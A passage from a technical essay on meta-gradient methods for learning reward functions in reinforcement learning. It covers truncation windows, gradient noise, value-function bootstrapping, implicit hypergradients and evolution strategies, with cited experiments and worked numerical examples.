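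This is decent evidence that a learned reward can make up for a short delay, but the test was mild. PPO collected 2,048 steps of experience before each round of policy updates, so the agent received about 100 rewards per round with a delay of 20 and about 50 with a delay of 40. The reward for nearly every action therefore arrived before the policy changed. Discounting also had little effect, since $0.99^{20}$ is about 0.82 and $0.99^{40}$ is about 0.67.

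The delay did affect PPO in another way. PPO gives later rewards less direct weight than the discount factor alone would, and relies on its value function for the rest. With the settings in these experiments, a reward 20 steps away had a direct weight of $(0.99\times0.95)^{20}\approx0.29$. That is a real handicap, but a single reward at the end of a 1,000-step episode would be a much better test because the handicap would be far larger.

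The Atari experiments are even less informative about late or rare rewards. The agent played 16 copies of a game in parallel and updated its policy after every five steps, so rewards more than five steps ahead affected the update only through a value function's prediction. That works only when rewards are frequent enough to train the value function. A2C already did well on all 15 games, which include Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man but not Montezuma's Revenge, the standard example of an Atari game with rare points.

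### Delay across policy updates

The experiments with delayed rewards did not address a longer kind of delay, which spans multiple policy updates. The agent uses its learned reward in every policy update, and each update starts from the policy produced by the last. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (2019) notes that, for meta-gradients in general, changing a parameter of the learning rule affects all future updates, not only the next one.

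Write $\theta_k$ for the policy's parameters after $k$ updates, and suppose the system measures the primary return after $K$ updates. The second factor of the meta-gradient is then

$$\frac{d\theta_K}{d\eta}=\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\big[(I+A_{K-1})\cdots(I+A_{i+1})\big]\,B_i .$$

$B_i$ is the direct effect of the learned reward on update $i$, counting from zero. The bracket carries that effect forward through the later updates. In it, $A_j$ describes how update $j$ depends on the policy it starts from, and $I$, the identity matrix, represents the part of the policy that passes through unchanged. No updates follow the last one, so its term has no bracket.

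LIRPG is the case $K=1$, where the sum contains only $B_0$. An Atari run of 50 million steps contained 625,000 policy updates, and each of LIRPG's gradients covered one of them. Other systems carry the calculation through several updates, and the number they cover is called the truncation window. The calculation treats every effect beyond the window as zero.

### A cost now and a gain fifty updates later

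Suppose raising one parameter of the learned reward makes the agent explore more. Each unit of increase lowers the primary return after the first policy update by 1, because exploring takes time away from earning reward. Itraises the return after the fiftieth update by 10, because the agent has found something better. The returns after the updates in between don't change. The total effect is +9, so the parameter should go up.

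A window of five updates includes the −1 but leaves out the +10. With an outer step size of 0.1, the system lowers the parameter by 0.1 when it should have raised it by 0.9. Playing more episodes would only make the estimate of −1 more precise. Lengthening the window doesn't correct the error until it reaches 50 updates, which is long enough to include the +10.

If the agent explores anyway and the gain arrives at update 50, a five-update window covers only updates 46 to 50. The system therefore credits the gain to the learned reward as it was during those updates. A value function that predicts returns beyond the window could supply the missing 10 if its predictions are accurate.

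*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this error in a simpler setting, where the system tunes a learning rate instead of a reward. The first problem was to minimise a bowl-shaped function of 1,000 variables, steep in some directions and shallow in others, using noisy gradients. Choosing the best learning rate and momentum for the next step alone led to an expected loss of 63.86 after 250 steps, compared with 4.25 for a schedule optimised over all 250 steps. Even the best fixed settings reached 42.19.

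A lower learning rate reduces the noise in the steep directions, which lowers the loss at once, but it almost stops progress in the shallow directions. The one-step method therefore cut the learning rate far too early. Without noise, it found the same schedule as the method with a long window, so a short window isn't always harmful.

Wu and colleagues then trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using learning-rate schedules optimised for different numbers of steps. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with the schedule optimised for 100 steps than with the one optimised for all 20,000, though the gap in classification errors was smaller. They had optimised each objective thoroughly, so the short horizon caused the worse result, and a better outer optimiser can make the final result worse when the horizon is too short.

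These experiments didn't involve learned rewards, but scaling up a learned reward makes the policy take larger steps, much as a higher learning rate would. A reward trained with a short window could easily make those steps too small in the same way.

### Why not use a longer window?

One obstacle is memory, because the standard way to differentiate through a training run works backwards from the result and needs the run's intermediate states. According to *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025), a straightforward program stores the network's parameters, optimiser state and all internal activations for every update in the window. Checkpointing, a common technique, stores only the parameters and optimiser state for each update and recomputes the activations when it needs them. This needs far less memory, but the amount still grows in proportion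 to the length of the window.

One checkpoint of a billion-parameter policy trained with Adam takes about 12 gigabytes at four bytes per number. An 80-gigabyte graphics processor could hold six checkpoints, and a window of 1,000 updates would need 12 terabytes. Small policies like those of the MuJoCo robots avoid this memory problem, but computing time is still a problem. Computing a gradient through an entire training run takes at least as much computation as the run itself, and reward learning needs thousands of these gradients.

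Kemaev and colleagues reorganised the calculation to give the same gradient with less memory. In 80% of the configurations they tested, this reduced the memory for activations and other temporary results by about three quarters, and in the best cases by more than 90%. The median time saving was 12%. But the method doesn't reduce the memory for checkpoints, which is the part that grows with the window, so it helps more with larger models than with longer windows. The main tests covered only two, four or eight updates.

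Recent work in other areas has run into the same limits. *NoiseRater* (2026) uses meta-gradients to judge which noise samples are most useful for training an image generator. Each additional update in the window added about 3 GPU-hours to a training run of 2,000 outer updates. With a window of seven, the system failed to learn a useful ranking within that budget. The experimenters kept the outer learning rate fixed, so a lower one might have prevented the failure. *PERK* (2025), which trains language models to absorb long documents by updating their parameters, saves memory by differentiating through only the last few updates. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* still uses a single update, as LIRPG did in 2018.

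### Longer windows give noisier gradients

A longer window also accumulates more noise, so more memory and faster processors would not be enough. In the fifty-update example, suppose the estimated effect on each update's return has an independent error of 3. Over fifty updates, these errors add up to about $3\sqrt{50}\approx21$, more than twice the true effect of 9. Reducing the error to 4.5 would take about 22 repetitions of the whole window, or 1,100 policy updates' worth of episodes, for a single change to the learned reward.

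In practice, the errors also multiply. If each factor $I+A_j$ in the formula stretches the gradient by 10% in some direction, fifty of them stretch it about 117-fold. If each shrinks it by 10%, about 0.5% remains.

*One Step at a Time* (Bonnet, Caron and colleagues, 2021) measured the trade-off on Snake, a game in which the player collects fruit on a 12-by-12 board and grows longer with each piece. A2C trained the policy, and meta-gradients tuned four of A2C's settings, including the discount factor. For each outer update, the system made several policy updates in a row, measured the result and differentiated back through all of them. It then kept only the first policy update, so that every version trained its policy on the same amount of experience.

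| Policy updates in the window | Final return | Noise in the meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 ± 3 | – |
| 1 | 85 ± 28 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 ± 15 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 ± 7 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 ± 9 | 23.5 |
| 1 to 3, mixed | 115 ± 2 | 1.7 |
| 1 to 5, mixed | 113 ± 12 | 2.6 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds, and the noise is the gradient's standard deviation relative to the one-update case. Among the plain versions, a window of three updates did best, and a window of ten did no better than a single update. With only three seeds and a spread of 28 in one row, only the general pattern is reliable. The last column probably overstates the disadvantage of long windows, because a gradient that adds up the effects of ten updates may itself be several times larger.

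The mixed versions average the gradients for every window up to the maximum, with less weight on the longer ones. For a maximum of $n$ updates, each weight is $1-1/n$ times the one before. Mixing reduced the noise of the three-update version from 4.6 to 1.7 with no loss of performance. In the fifty-update example, a mixture of up to five updates would still get the sign wrong, but a mixture of up to fifty would get it right. The gain would have about 37% of the cost's weight, which is enough because the gain is ten times larger.

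A second experiment suggests that long windows do worse because of noise rather than because they look further ahead. Bonnet and colleagues used a prediction task with only ten states, which made it practical to average 256 gradient estimates for every outer update. With most of the noise gone, windows of five and ten updates learned faster than a window of one and reached a lower error. But their method plays new episodes for every update it looks ahead, including the updates it discards, so a longer window multiplies the expense when the primary reward is costly.

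### The learned reward also changes the agent's experience

The formula for the second factor treats the agent's episodes as fixed, but an early change to the policy also changes which episodes the agent plays later, and therefore what it learns from them. This omission matters most for exploration. For example, if a learned reward encourages the agent to open unfamiliar doors, most of the benefit comes from what the agent finds behind them.

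A sampling correction adds the missing effect by crediting the learned reward for making the earlier batches of episodes more likely if high returns followed. In a one-update window the correction is zero, because the only batch comes from a starting policy that the calculation treats as constant. LIRPG can therefore omit the correction without changing its gradient, but a version with a longer window could not.

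Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, tested the correction on a simulated slot machine with 30 arms, nearly all of which gave almost no reward on average. The meta-gradient tuned two learning rates, one for the agent's first eight policy updates and one for the remaining 21. Even with every update in the window, the uncorrected gradient was still biased and moved the learning rates away from their best values. With the correction, they converged to the same values as under a slow but unbiased method that directly measured the effect of small changes in the learning rates.

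They also compared estimates with the true gradient at 25 settings near the optimum, for windows of up to 79 updates. The bias generally fell as the window grew, though not at every step. Only the full window with the full correction is guaranteed to be unbiased, and its variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of a single uncorrected update. (Part of the difference arose because the uncorrected gradient was itself about ten times too small.)

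The usual ways of reducing noise work badly here. Playing more episodes per policy update makes the correction noisier, because the correction includes a term for every episode in the batch. Subtracting a value function's prediction reduces the noise but introduces a new bias, because the value function has learned from the same earlier episodes.

The last experiment used a five-by-five room with two objects, worth 1 and −1, that swapped values every 6,400 steps. The meta-gradient trained a small network that controlled how randomly the agent behaved. The window length, which ranged from 8 to 64 updates, affected the results most. The sampling correction seemed to help with shorter windows but made learning very slow with longer ones.

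Vuorio and colleagues also tried evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient by making random changes to the parameters and comparing the results. The noise in these estimates grows more slowly with the length of the window, and over the full-length slot-machine run they were less noisy than the corrected gradient. In the room, evolution strategies learned quickly at first, then got worse. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was good enough to train complex sets of parameters over long periods. All of their tasks were simple, and the slot-machine experiment had only two parameters, while a typical reward network has thousands.

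### Have newer methods closed the gap?

*DRILL* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a shortened meta-gradient differs in direction from the exact one. The system trains a video simulator in which a robot's policy practises, adjusting the simulator so that one policy update inside it improves the policy's results in the target environment. To save computation, it cuts the chain of derivatives after two steps. On two problems small enough for an exact calculation, the shortened gradient had cosine similarities of 0.74 and 0.71 to the exact one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A small step along the shortened gradient therefore achieves a little under three quarters of the improvement of an equally long step along the exact one.

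That is accurate enough to be useful, but the whole chain lies within one policy update, so the measurement doesn't cover effects that appear many updates later. The accompanying convergence proof assumes that the error shrinks by a constant factor with each extra step of depth. In the fifty-update example, the error wouldn't shrink until the window was long enough to include the gain.

The robot experiments also provide some evidence on delay within an episode. Kang and colleagues compared their meta-gradient with an approximation that takes less compute and ignores effects more than one time step ahead. The meta-gradient's success rate was 1.8 percentage points higher when the practice episodes lasted 20 steps, 5.2 points higher at 50 steps and 8.1 points higher at 200. But its success rate peaked at 83.4% with 100 steps and fell to 78.6% with 200, because the simulated episodes had become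 too inaccurate.

*Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives worst-case bounds on the error from cutting the chain, for systems that learn a good starting point for training. Let $c$ be the step size times the largest curvature of the training loss. If training takes $K$ updates and the system differentiates through only the last $L$, the error is at most

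$$(1+c)^K-(1+c)^L$$

times the size of the final gradient. For $K=50$, $L=5$ and $c=0.1$, the bound is about 115.8, hardly better than the 116.4 for ignoring the chain altogether. The paper's alternative drops the most complicated products of curvature terms and keeps the simpler ones from all fifty updates. At the same setting of five, this lowers the bound to about 35. With $c=0.01$ the difference is dramatic: 0.00002 instead of 0.59. Gentle training therefore allows a much better approximation, but the system still has to make all fifty updates before it can compute the gradient.

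Another approach keeps the segments short but carries a record from one to the next. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), which concerns systems that learn their own training algorithm, uses a method called persistent evolution strategies. It runs several copies of the training process and makes new random changes to each copy's outer parameters in every segment. It then relates each segment's results to the running total of that copy's changes, so a late result still counts towards an early change. The gradient estimate is unbiased even though each segment is short. For reward learning, though, every copy would need its own supply of primary reward.

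### Outcomes that arrive after training

Suppose a tutoring program trains for one month, and its primary reward is the pupils' exam results nine months later. During training, the system cannot compute the first factor of the meta-gradient, no matter how long its window or how large its memory.

The designer could save a record of the training run and update the learned reward once the results arrive. This would be too late for the original policy, but the next one could train on the improved reward. Each cycle would take ten months, which allows twelve updates in a decade. More pupils would make each update more accurate but would not make it arrive sooner.

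The alternative is to use a surrogate outcome, such as a practice test at the end of the month. The meta-gradient then arrives on time, but it trains the learned reward to raise practice-test scores. If drilling pupils on the format of the practice test raises those scores but not exam scores, the learned reward will encourage drilling, and nobody will find out for another nine months.

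## Can a better estimate of long-run value carry late outcomes back to the learned reward?

A truncation window leaves out every outcome that arrives after it, but a system can sometimes account for those outcomes by predicting them. A chess player can give up a pawn for a better position without playing the game to the end, because they know from experience what such positions are worth. Similarly, if a value function correctly predicts how much primary reward the rest of training will bring, the outer loop can add that prediction to the reward inside the window when it computes the meta-gradient.

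### Judging the learned reward over a lifetime

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues built a reward learner that evaluates the learned reward by lifetime return rather than the single-episode return that LIRPG used. Lifetime return is the discounted primary reward an agent collects from the start of training, when its policy is random, to the end. When a lifetime ends, a new agent starts with a new random policy and a new task from the same family, and only the learned reward and the value function carry over.

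The learned reward is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of its inputs. Those inputs are the agent's whole history, including states, actions, primary rewards and the ends of episodes, so the network can reward an agent for entering a room the first time but not the hundredth. The policy's only input is the current state, and it trains on the learned reward alone.

The meta-gradient has the same two factors as before:

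$$\nabla_\eta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,G^{life}_t\,\nabla_{\theta_t}\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\eta\theta_t\,\big].$$

$G^{life}_t$ is the lifetime return from step $t$ onwards. An exact calculation would follow $\nabla_\eta\theta_t$ back through thousands of policy updates, but Zheng and colleagues cut the chain after five. They estimate the lifetime return as

$$G^{life}_t\approx\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r^{ex}_{t+k+1}+\gamma^n V_\phi(h_{t+n}),$$

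where $h_{t+n}$ is the history up to step $t+n$. $V_\phi$, the lifetime value function, is a separate recurrent network that reads the same history and predicts the primary reward still to come in that lifetime. Its parameters follow

$$\phi'=\phi+\alpha'\big(G^{life}_t-V_\phi(h_t)\big)\nabla_\phi V_\phi(h_t),$$

which moves each prediction towards the rewards that followed plus a later prediction. Over many lifetimes, the influence of a late reward spreads back to earlier and earlier histories.

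Suppose the learned reward gets an agent to try an unfamiliar object, and the object turns out to give a high task reward. The agent may need many more episodes to learn to go to it every time. But the agent's history now includes that high reward, so a well-trained value function's prediction rises at once, and the outer loop credits the learned reward with the rise. The outer loop can credit the learned reward only through its effects on what the agent does inside the window, so it still misses policy changes that affect behaviour only later.

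### What the learned rewards did in four small worlds

Zheng and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds, where they used each learned reward to train new agents and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. In Random ABC, a small room contains three objects, A, B and C, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one of them or after ten steps. Each object's reward stays the same for a lifetime of 50 episodes but differs between lifetimes. It is between −1 and 1 for A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C.

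An agent that cares only about the current episode should go to C, where the average reward is 0.25, compared with 0 at A. Trying A once lowers its expected reward by 0.25. But an agent that knows both rewards can always pick the better one, which raises its average to about 0.40. It recovers the lost reward within two more episodes and gains almost 7 points over its lifetime. The learned reward encouraged agents to try A and C in the first few episodes and then return to whichever had given more reward. They did nearly as well as a hand-written strategy that follows the same plan.

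In Empty Rooms, the agent looks for an invisible goal that stays in one place for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, then to go straight back to it. Agents learned faster with it than with the primary reward, either alone or with an added bonus for rarely visited places. That bonus kept distracting them after they had found the goal.

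Key-Box comes closest to having the rare, delayed rewards that make reward learning attractive. The agent must fetch a key, which gives no reward, before it can open one of three boxes with the same payoffs as A, B and C. The agent, key and boxes start each episode in random places, so there are more than three billion possible states. Agents trained on the primary reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward explored almost optimally.

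The rarity of reward may not be the only reason for that contrast. A box picked at random gives a reward of zero on average, so even an agent that used the key would gain nothing on average until it could tell the boxes apart.

When Zheng and colleagues replaced the lifetime return with the episode return, results got worse in Key-Box, Random ABC and a version of Random ABC with changing payoffs. The episode return penalises an agent for trying A whenever A turns out badly, even though the information is useful later. In Empty Rooms the choice of return made little difference, presumably because looking for the goal also helps in the current episode. Results got much worse in all four worlds when the learned reward could depend only on the current time step and not on the agent's history.

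The outer loop, however, used a discount factor of 0.99 per time step, so rewards more than 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of their value, while a Key-Box lifetime can last 500,000 steps. In the version of Random ABC with changing payoffs, A and C swap values every 250 episodes. The learned reward began to penalise the agent's usual choice a few episodes before each swap, which is about as far ahead as this discount factor allows. The penalty made the agent's behaviour more random and helped it adapt.

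In the earlier example, a reward change causes a loss of 1 after the first policy update and a gain of 10 after the fiftieth. In Random ABC, the policy changes every four steps, so the gain is 200 steps away and counts as 1.3, just enough to outweigh the loss. In Key-Box, the policy changes every 16 steps, so the gain is 800 steps away and counts as only 0.003. The outer loop would then move the reward in the wrong direction even with a perfect value function. The experiments are good evidence that a value function can carry outcomes across several episodes, but they don't show that it can do so across thousands of policy updates.

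### Where did the first successes come from?

A value function trained only on zeros predicts zero, so the Key-Box system must have found some boxes without its help. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often untrained agents opened a box, but random movement was probably enough. The number of states is consistent with a nine-by-nine room, where there are about 3.07 billion ways to place an agent, a key and three boxes. An agent moving at random through such a room for 100 steps will quite often touch the key and then a box, so success was probably much more common than in the ten-choice task.

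The method also has many chances to reach a success by luck, because it runs 64 lifetimes in parallel, each with its own random policy and task. It averages their meta-gradients, so one lucky agent helps to train the reward that all of them share. In the ten-choice task, 64 lifetimes of 5,000 random episodes would contain about 310 successes. With twenty choices, the chance of even one success in those 320,000 episodes would be only 26%. Starting each lifetime with a new policy also undoes some of the drift that an untrained reward causes, although the same reward pushes every new policy in the same direction.

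All this takes a lot of primary reward. Zheng and colleagues updated each learned reward 200,000 times. In Key-Box, each update used five stretches of 16 steps from each of 64 lifetimes, for a total of about a billion steps and at least 2,000 complete lifetimes. Random ABC has short lifetimes, so it used more than 500,000 of them. Simulating small rooms takes little compute, but with the tutoring program's ten-month cycle, 2,000 lifetimes would take about 27 years, even with 64 programs running at once.

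Later agents can reuse the learned reward, so the effort of learning it is shared among them. It helped train agents with reversed controls or extra moves, and agents that used a different learning algorithm, Q-learning. When the controls stayed the same, though, RL², which learns a policy with memory instead of a reward, did better.

### A value function with the wrong discount

An accurate value function can still bias the meta-gradient if it predicts the wrong quantity. Agents often learn with a low discount factor to make their updates less noisy, while the outer loop evaluates long-run results with a higher one. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, found that existing systems used the agent's own value function for both the agent's updates and the outer loop.

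Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives a reward of 2 after 50 steps. An outer loop that doesn't discount should favor the second. But if the agent's discount factor is 0.95, its value function estimates the late reward at only about 0.16 just after the button press. An outer loop that uses this estimate will rank the second button lower. If it is tuning the discount factor, it will then reduce the factor and make the estimate even smaller, although the agent needs a factor above 0.986 to prefer the second button.

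In Discounting Chain, a toy environment where an early choice determines a later reward, Bonnet and colleagues gave the system exact value functions, so the only error came from the discount. Starting from 0.95, standard meta-gradients failed to raise the discount factor, and the agents settled on a short-sighted policy. The remedy is to train a second output of the value network with the outer loop's discount factor and use it only in the outer loop. With this change, the agents solved the task. In the game Snake, starting from a discount factor of 0.8, agents with the correction reached the same final return as those without it, but sooner. Bonnet and colleagues chose low starting values to make the effect easy to see, so it would probably be smaller in a well-tuned system.

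These agents tuned a discount factor, but the error would be worse for a learned reward. If the policy trains only on the learned reward, its value function predicts that reward, which isn't a reliable measure of performance on the task. The lifetime value function avoids this because it is a separate network that predicts primary reward using the outer loop's discount factor. This correction can't help, though, if that discount factor is too low to give enough weight to the outcome that matters.

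### Using the learner's own future as a target

Another way to look past the window is to run the agent further ahead without differentiating through the extra updates. Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, let the agent make $K$ updates that the system will differentiate, followed by $L-1$ more under the same learned settings and one final update on the true objective. The policy at the end becomes a fixed target, $\pi_{\tilde\theta}$. The outer loop then changes the settings $\eta$ so that the agent gets closer to the target within its first $K$ updates:

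$$\eta'=\eta-\beta\,\nabla_\eta D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\tilde\theta}\,\big\|\,\pi_{\theta_K(\eta)}\big).$$

The derivative covers only $K$ updates, so looking further ahead doesn't require differentiating through more of them. The method assumes that the agent's later policies are better than its earlier ones.

Flennerhag and colleagues first tested the method in a grid world with two objects that swapped values every 100,000 steps. The outer loop tuned how strongly the agent was rewarded for acting randomly. Differentiating through one update, with a target taken seven updates later, worked better than differentiating through eight updates.

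In tests on 57 Atari games, the outer loop tuned many settings of the learning algorithm. The median score rose from about 350% of human performance with ordinary meta-gradients to about 610%. Longer targets accounted for only about 30% of that gain, and the rest came from changes in how the system measured distance to the target and computed the final update. Bonnet and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the method still did worse than humans on Bowling, Solaris and Skiing, three games known for delayed rewards.

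Neither test involved a learned reward, and a rare primary reward would be a particular problem here. Only the final update uses the true objective. If the batch for that update contains no success, the update does nothing, and the target is just the policy that further training on the learned reward would have produced. Suppose an untrained reward moves a policy from 50% to 55% on the wrong button within the window, and to 65% by the time it reaches the target. The outer loop will then adjust the reward so that the policy reaches 65% sooner. Flennerhag and colleagues saw a related failure when they left out the update on the true objective, and concluded that the target needs to depend partly on that objective.

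### What DeepMind's discovered learning rule adds

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is the largest demonstration of meta-gradients so far, though it learned a whole update rule instead of a reward. A neural network takes an agent's predictions and rewards as input and determines how to update the agent's policy and predictions. Many agents use the same network in different games. The system estimates how well they perform after their updates, then differentiates that estimate through the updates to train the network. The resulting rule, DiscoRL, matched or beat leading human-designed algorithms on several benchmarks, including some not used in its training.

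Oh and colleagues made the long chains of derivatives practical to compute with several methods, including the mixed-mode differentiation and checkpointing discussed earlier, but a window still can't cover an agent's whole training. According to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, each agent trained for between 20 million and 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. The version of the rule trained only on Atari used about 34 billion steps, and the final version took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores.

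Gaspard repeated the discovery procedure with about 225 million steps. Measuring the agents' performance for the outer loop took 43 million of them, or 19%. The training games came from random neural networks and gave a reward at every step, which Gaspard chose so that a small budget would provide a useful signal. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games but did worse than DQN, a standard algorithm, on all six designed by humans. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed arm to build momentum before it can reach the goal, agents almost always failed during the first 500,000 steps, though four out of five eventually learned the task.

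The computing methods and the practice of averaging over many agents should also work for learned rewards. Experience from other tasks helps less with learned rewards than with update rules. A good update rule can be much the same whether a game gives points often or rarely, so a game with frequent points can help train a rule for one with rare points. But a learned reward also has to reflect what is worth pursuing in a particular world. In Key-Box, it had to reflect that the key matters, and experience from a game without keys would not have helped with that.

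### Differentiating the solution instead of the steps

An implicit hypergradient ignores the individual training steps and asks how the finished policy would change if the reward changed. ("Hypergradient" is another name for the derivative that the outer loop needs.) Write $J^{in}(\eta,\theta)$ for the expected return in learned reward, and $\theta^*(\eta)$ for policy parameters that maximise it. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to $\theta$ is zero, and it must stay zero when $\eta$ changes. If the maximum is well behaved, this gives

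$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta}=-\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J^{in}\big]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\eta}J^{in}.$$

This expression replaces the second factor. It doesn't need a truncation window or a record of earlier updates, but the bracket contains a second derivative for every pair of policy parameters. A policy with a million parameters has a trillion such pairs. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues add in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that an agent can't efficiently estimate these derivatives from the states and rewards it observes. Their algorithm avoids the second derivatives by penalising the policy for falling short of the highest possible learned reward.

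Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, also avoid second derivatives. They add a bonus for random behaviour, with weight $\tau$, to the inner objective. The best policy then has a known form, in which each action's probability is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the total learned reward and bonus expected after the action. They use this to fit a reward to human preferences, but the same derivation works for a primary reward:

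$$\nabla_\eta J^{ex}=\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A^{ex}(s_t,a_t)\,\big(W(s_t,a_t)-U(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The advantage $A^{ex}$ is how much more primary return an action brings than the policy's average in that state. $W$ adds up how strongly $\eta$ affects the learned rewards expected after the action, and $U$ is the average of $W$ over actions. The system can learn $W$ and $U$ much as it learns any value function. In the two-button example, with $\eta_A=0$, $\eta_B=0.5$ and $\tau=1$, a policy fully trained on the learned reward presses A 38% of the time. The formula gives 0.235 for $\eta_A$ and −0.235 for $\eta_B$, so it corrects both parameters.

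The guarantees for these methods depend on strong assumptions. Saxena and colleagues assume that the policy network can closely approximate the best policy, and any shortfall leaves an error that more data can't remove. Zeng and colleagues assume that an episode can start in any state and that every policy keeps visiting every state. This assumption removes much of the difficulty of a rare reward before learning starts. If episodes of the ten-choice task started equally often at each of the ten points along the correct sequence, a random agent would succeed about 10% of the time instead of 0.1%.

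Implicit gradients also don't account for how long the agent takes to reach its final policy. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, build on a classic result about potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for entering promising states and penalizes it for leaving them, without changing the best policy. Shaping can make learning much faster. But because the final policy stays the same, the implicit gradient for shaping is zero, which gives the outer loop no signal to add it. This is a serious drawback when a designer wants a learned reward mainly to speed up learning.

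Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, judge the policy that a real training run returns, so the speed of learning counts. They replace each learned reward with a weighted coin flip with the same average. With a reward limit of 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 62.5% and −2 otherwise. The learned reward affects training only through known probabilities, so the system can estimate the outer gradient from the flips and the final result, without differentiating any policy update. The estimate is unbiased for runs of any length.

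But it can be extremely noisy. If one parameter shifts every reward equally and the rewards are near zero, each flip adds ½ or −½ to a sum that multiplies the final result. After a million flips, the sum is typically about 500 in magnitude. Reducing the noise to the size of the policy's total improvement would take about 250,000 training runs.

The table gives the number of samples that guarantees an error of $\varepsilon$. The error measures how far the outer loop is from a point where its gradient is zero.

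| Method | Inner problem | Samples grow like | Increase when the error halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | Fixed bonus for randomness | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4-fold |
| Zeng and colleagues | Fixed bonus for randomness | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8-fold |
| Saxena and Aggarwal | Safety or resource limits | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ | 256-fold |
| Zeng and colleagues | Bonus that fades to zero | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | 1,024-fold |

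These are upper limits under different assumptions, so they don't show which method is faster in practice. They also count samples from both loops, even though training a policy on the learned reward alone uses no primary reward. The steep growth in the last row shows how much the theory relies on the bonus for randomness. Zeng and colleagues tested their algorithm on a grid world and on training a small language model to write happy tweets, but neither test provides much evidence about rare or late rewards.

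### Every estimate needs observed outcomes

The implicit gradient formula multiplies all its information about the learned reward by $A^{ex}$, which the system must estimate from primary reward. Kusaka and colleagues use a formula with the same structure for a leader that changes another agent's environment, weighted by the leader's gain in its own reward. If every observed outcome is zero, the estimated advantage is zero for every action, however accurately the system has learned $W$ and $U$. The coin-flip method multiplies its sum by the difference in primary return between the final and starting policies, which is also zero if neither policy ever succeeds.

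Once successes occur, a value function can make better use of them, but the saving in episodes may be modest. In the ten-choice task, suppose the value function has to learn that an agent that has made nine right choices will succeed half the time. Estimating this with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 visits to that situation. A random agent gets there once in 512 episodes on average, so the estimate takes about 51,000 episodes, compared with 102,000 to measure the overall success rate equally well without a value function.

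## What is gained by searching over reward functions without a meta-gradient?

A system can also improve a learned reward by trial and error. It trains an agent on each of several reward functions, measures how much primary reward the trained agents earn, and uses these scores to decide what to try next. Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through thousands of candidates, and *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment that evolved the parameters of an intrinsic reward to control how much a group of robots explored. Newer methods choose their candidates more carefully. None of these methods differentiates through the policy's updates, so they need neither a truncation window nor the memory to store one, but every score requires a training run.

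### How evolution strategies work

Evolution strategies estimate a gradient from scores alone. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used them to train policies, and the same update works for the parameters $\eta$ of a learned reward:

$$\eta\leftarrow\eta+\beta\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

The system draws $n$ random vectors $\epsilon_i$, each with one number per reward parameter. It adds each vector, scaled down by $\sigma$, to the current parameters $\eta$, which gives $n$ slightly different reward functions. It then trains a separate agent on each reward function and measures the primary return $F_i$ that the agent earns. Finally, it moves $\eta$, with step size $\beta$, towards the changes that had high returns and away from those that had low ones.

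Consider again the reward parameter that costs the agent 1 after the first policy update and gains it 10 after the fiftieth. Let $\sigma=0.1$, and try one increase and one decrease, so $\epsilon$ is 1 and −1. Over a run of fifty updates, the increase raises the total by 0.9 and the decrease lowers it by 0.9. The estimated gradient is

$$\frac{0.9\times1+(-0.9)\times(-1)}{2\times0.1}=9,$$

which is exactly right. A meta-gradient with a five-update window gave −1.

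The estimate has no truncation bias because the agent goes through all fifty updates before the system scores it. The score includes late effects and the learned reward's effect on which episodes the agent plays. A long-window meta-gradient captures this second effect only with a noisy correction. The method slightly blurs the objective because it follows the average score over random changes of size $\sigma$. The run must also last long enough for the outcome to arrive.

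Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in an ordinary policy gradient grows with the number of time steps, while the noise in evolution strategies does not. What matters instead is the number of parameters. Suppose the scores are exact and change linearly with the reward parameters. With $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs of opposite changes, the random error in the estimated gradient is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+1}{n}}$$

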